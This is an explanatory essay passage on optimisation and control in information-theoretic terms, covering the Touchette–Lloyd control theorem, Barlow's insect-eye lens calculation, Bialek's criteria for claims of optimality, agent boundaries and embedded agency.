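### Caring about everything

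Setting the switch is an improvement only because nobody cares what happens to the record or the photon. Yudkowsky concludes that if our preferences didn't divide the world into variables we care about and variables we don't, the second law would make optimisation impossible. He calls the extreme case "maxentropy preferences".

Suppose somebody wants both the switch and the record to end at 1. The machine starts in one of two states, and any reversible rule takes these to two different final states. At most one of those final states can have both bits at 1, so no reversible rule can succeed from both starting states.

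Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. Suppose the person wants each bit to be at 1 and values both bits equally. The possible starting states have zero or one bit at 1, an average of 0.5, and the possible final states have one or two, an average of 1.5. The machine has made things better on average for someone who cares about every variable, by using up the order in the blank record.

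The claim works better for preferences that follow no pattern. If every exact state of the world had a random value between 0 and 1, the average value of a million states would nearly always be within 0.001 of a half. An action that leaves just 20 bits undetermined can end in any of about a million states, so all actions would be about equally good for somebody who couldn't control those 20 bits. Nobody can control the motion of every molecule in a room, so a useful ordering has to ignore most of what molecules do, even when it ranks states of the whole universe.

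### What a controller has to know

If the machine couldn't read the switch, it could still flip it or leave it alone, but neither would make the switch's position more certain. The theorem behind the guessing game, from Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), limits how much a reading can help. The entropy removed is at most the mutual information plus the most that any action could remove without a reading.

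For the switch, the blind term is zero because flipping only exchanges the two positions. If both positions are equally likely, a correct reading supplies one bit of information and lets the machine remove one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

The proof treats a controller with a sensor as a collection of blind controllers, one for each possible reading. *Proof Explained* points out that the amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the system, on average, is by definition the mutual information between the two. The action that follows can't remove more of the remaining uncertainty than the best blind action could, so the total reduction is at most the mutual information plus the reduction from the best blind action.

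Touchette and Lloyd also consider a sensor that makes mistakes. If it misreads the switch one time in ten, its reading supplies 0.53 bits, and the machine leaves the switch at "saved" 90% of the time. If the switch was already at "saved" nine times in ten, the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits, but following its readings doesn't improve on the existing 90% success rate. A sensor that is always wrong supplies a full bit. A machine that follows its readings removes all the entropy from the switch and destroys the world every time. The amount of information limits how far a controller can narrow down the outcome, but doesn't determine whether that outcome is good.

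One bit of information can sometimes remove more than one extra bit of entropy, though not in the case of the switch. For example, 100 switches in unknown positions might sit behind a lock with 1,024 equally likely combinations. The right combination sets every switch to 1, and a wrong one does nothing. A blind guess removes about 0.1 bits of entropy, while somebody who knows the combination has 10 bits of information and removes 100. The theorem still holds because its blind term is the most entropy that acting blind can remove from any starting distribution. That includes distributions in which the combination is certain, so the blind term is 100 bits.

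The lock turns many different arrangements of the switches into the same one. This can't be reversed from the switches alone, so the surroundings must absorb the 100 bits. If we count the surroundings as part of the system, every change becomes one-to-one and the blind term falls to zero. Ten bits of information can then remove at most ten bits of entropy from the whole. Someone who counts only the switches as the system can therefore find far more optimisation than someone who includes everything the switches affect.

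Controlling some systems takes a constant supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a rule that replaces a number x with 3.7825x(1 − x) at every step. A value of about 0.7355 would stay the same, but a small error near it grows by a factor of nearly 1.8 per step, so an error of 0.001 becomes 0.018 after five steps. Each step adds about 0.83 bits of uncertainty, and a controller has to gather at least that much information per step to keep the number in place. A controller that made small changes to the multiplier 3.7825 held the number near 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150. When the controller switched off, the chaotic motion returned at once.

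*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies similar reasoning to a more complicated system, reducing the drag of a turbulent fluid by acting on the flow at a wall. It also credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general cost functions, which can reflect whether an outcome is good as well as how uncertain it is. In all of this work, a controller acts on something other than itself. One part of the universe can control another in this sense, but the universe as a whole has no outside controller to take the measurements.

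### Effects at a distance

A thermostat in one flat slightly affects the flats around it, and perhaps next month's weather. John Wentworth has explained why an analyst can usually leave such effects out. He argues that optimising something distant has to work through whatever lies between, and that bits of optimisation can only be lost over a distance, which is also the title of his May 2022 post.

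Suppose a lever controls a distant lamp, and would be up or down with equal chance if nobody touched it. Somebody who sets it to "up" has steered it by one bit. If the line to the lamp reverses one signal in ten, the lamp comes on 90% of the time instead of 50%, a change of 0.53 bits as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an equally noisy line carries the signal on to a second lamp, that lamp comes on 82% of the time, and only 0.32 bits are left. A perfect line would lose no bits, but no line can add any, because it transmits a signal the same way whether the signal was chosen or arose by chance.

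Amplifiers are only apparent exceptions, because they can release a great deal of energy without adding any bits. Pressing a button may open a dam and release a million tonnes of water. If the chance of anyone pressing it on a given day is one in a thousand, pressing it today already counts as about 10 bits. The flood counts as no more than that, because it is at least as likely by default as the press that causes it.

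The argument requires that nothing reaches the distant variable by another route, and that what lies between works the same way with or without the optimiser. The default must also include other people's efforts. Suppose a friend will go to whichever of two railway stations a message names. The message steers her by at most one bit. If she wandered at random, her chance of arriving at any station would be far lower than one in two, but the rest of the steering comes from her own efforts, not the message.

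Where these conditions hold, an analysis can stop at a boundary. If the thermostat affects the street only through the walls of the flat, what passes through the walls limits how many bits the thermostat can contribute to anything outside.

### Saying what is best and what is possible

Scientists also need a boundary to test whether something is optimal. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, Bialek (2026) asks anyone who claims that a living system maximises some quantity X to define X precisely, say which alternatives are possible, and explain why X can't be arbitrarily large. Ideally, they should also measure X, compare it with its theoretical maximum, and derive predictions that other experiments can check.

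A classic example is the insect compound eye, which Horace Barlow analysed in 1952. The eye has many small lenses spread over a roughly spherical head, each pointing in a slightly different direction. The quantity to maximise is image sharpness, and the alternatives are lenses of different widths.

If the head has radius R and each lens has width d, neighbouring lenses point in directions about d/R apart, measured in radians. Wide lenses therefore give a coarse image. But light of wavelength λ spreads out as it passes through a small opening, which blurs the view through each lens over an angle of about λ/d. Narrow lenses therefore give a blurred image. The best compromise is where the two angles are equal:

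d/R = λ/d, so d = √(λR)

For a head with a radius of 1 millimetre and light with a wavelength of half a micrometre, the best width is about 22 micrometres:

| Lens width (micrometres) | Angle between lenses | Angle of blur |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6° | 2.9° |
| 22 | 1.3° | 1.3° |
| 50 | 2.9° | 0.6° |

Barlow checked the formula on insects from a museum in Cambridge. As it predicts, lens width grew with the square root of head radius, so a head with four times the radius had lenses about twice as wide. Lenses that grew in proportion to the head would have been four times as wide. The physicist Richard Feynman later made the same calculation for a bee and found agreement to within about 10%.

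The formula has no adjustable numbers, but it takes the size of the head and the wavelength of the light as given. A researcher can test whether the lenses are the right width without explaining why insects have small heads or why the Sun shines as it does. Those facts lie outside the boundary of the analysis, and they set the limit that makes the claim testable.

The same facts help predict where the formula should fail. In dim light, wider lenses are better because each collects more light. When an insect turns quickly in flight, the movement blurs its image, so finer lenses bring little benefit. Bialek expects large, slow insects that fly in bright sunlight to fit the formula best, and reports that this is roughly what biologists find.

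Sometimes researchers can measure performance directly. A blowfly has a nerve cell called H1 that responds to movement across a wide field of view. From one measurement of the cell's response, an observer can tell a movement of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about 75% of the time. That difference is roughly a tenth of the angle between neighbouring light receptors. Bialek and his collaborators used the noise in those receptors to calculate the best possible performance. The cell's performance was within a factor of two of that limit for about the first 30 milliseconds of the response.

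### Good results without fine tuning

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in 1979 that biologists were too quick to assign purposes to traits. They compared such traits to the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, the curved triangles between the arches that hold up the dome. The spandrels were there because the dome needed support, but artists decorated them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the arches to display the pictures.

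Bialek takes this as a caution rather than a refutation. He adds that the problem must be hard, because maximising X predicts very little if random designs do well on X. He considers the spandrels a good solution to the builders' problem, since few shapes would have held up the dome, while many would have served the artists.

Bialek's own work on the human retina is hard to reconcile with this condition. An insect's light receptors form a regular grid, while ours are arranged irregularly. In a model with 1,141 receptors, a regular grid gathered the most information about a scene, but a completely random arrangement was only a few per cent worse over a wide range of conditions. He infers that near-optimal performance doesn't require finely tuned parts, and that we should therefore expect a lot of variation between individuals. If he is right, variation doesn't rule out optimisation. But we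 would also expect variation if nothing had optimised the receptors' positions, so an irregular retina isn't evidence that something did.

Petter Holme raises a related worry in *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025). In 1949 the linguist George Zipf attributed the regular pattern in word frequencies to people's wish to save effort, and Benoit Mandelbrot turned this into a mathematical theory. Herbert Simon then obtained a similar pattern from a random growth process in which nobody aims at anything. Holme concludes that anyone who explains something by optimisation has to show that optimisation is happening. Barlow's measurements partly meet this requirement because they rule out simple proportional growth, but they don't show what process gave the lenses their width.

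### More than one boundary

One drawback of taking a bounded part of the world is that the choice of boundary can affect whether something is optimal. This problem is more specific than the general dependence on a reference frame. Abel and colleagues take an example from Nan Jiang (2019), who considered a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. We could count the whole network as the agent, or count only its last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. Jiang showed that the best policy can depend on this choice.

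Whether a system is optimal can depend on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a program receives one of four equally likely pictures, A, B, C or D. The correct response is "left" for A and B and "right" for C and D. The program's first stage labels A, B and C as "1" and D as "2", and its second stage receives only the label. The second stage answers "left" to 1 and "right" to 2, so it is correct three times out of four, which is the best possible using only these labels. The second stage is therefore optimal if we treat it as the agent, but the whole program is not, because a better program would get all four pictures right.

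Abel and colleagues mention the Markov blanket as one way to make boundaries precise. This is a set of variables that separates inside from outside statistically, meaning that once we know their values, learning more about the inside gives us no more information about the outside. For a thermostat, the blanket might consist of the temperature reading and the signal to the boiler. But a cubic metre of air in the room also has a blanket, the layer of air around it. We can use the definition to check whether a proposed boundary works, but not to choose among the many that do.

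### Agents inside the world they act on

A neat boundary between an agent and its environment also leaves out the ways the agent is part of the environment. For example, a thermostat's own electronics give off heat. If they warm its thermometer by half a degree, a thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep the room at 19.5. A diagram with only a temperature reading going in and a heating signal coming out omits this effect.

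Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski examine more serious versions of the problem in their work on embedded agency, the study of agents made of the same stuff as the world around them. As *The ground of optimization* summarises their work, a strict division between agent and world assumes that an agent's thinking affects the world only through the actions it chooses. That makes it hard to design agents that can examine and improve their own thinking, because such agents have to act on their own thinking.

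A strict division also causes trouble when an agent compares its options. Suppose a program has access to its own code and calculates that it will choose the first of two options. To evaluate the second option, it must calculate what would happen if it did something its code rules out. A chess program can avoid this problem because the rules of chess determine what follows from any legal move, whoever makes it, but a program that acts in the same world as its own code has no equivalent set of rules.

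Flint's definition doesn't divide the optimiser from what it optimises, but Touchette and Lloyd's theorem needs that division. An engineer deciding how good a sensor to buy is better off with an imperfect division than with none.

### Fuel and time

Any bounded optimiser eventually stops working without outside supplies. The machine with the switch uses up its blank records, and Flint's sealed chamber runs out of power. Besides his time limit T, Flint suggests that an analysis could assume an external power source.

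An external energy source would violate his requirement that the system be physically closed. The energy that enters the chamber must also be able to leave. Ten people at rest give off about a kilowatt of heat, so the builders in a well-insulated chamber would soon be in danger, however much electricity they had. Once heat can escape, Liouville's theorem no longer prevents many starting states in the chamber from leading to a finished house, because the heat carries away the differences between them. The Earth also releases heat, sending nearly as much energy into space as it receives from the Sun, but in about 20 times as many photons, which carry away far more entropy than the sunlight brought in.

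A time limit is easier to add, but it can change whether a system counts as optimising. Suppose a room loses 2 kilowatts of heat and its only fuel is a gas cylinder that holds 130 kilowatt-hours. The thermostat can keep the room at 20 degrees for 65 hours, so the room is an optimising system over a day but not over a week. A limit can also be too short, since a seedling doesn't become a full-grown tree in a week. Flint observes that people who describe a thermostat don't usually add that the house will decay in the distant future, and for a house this omission does no harm. The universe can't have an external power source, so anyone applying his definition to it has to choose a time limit.
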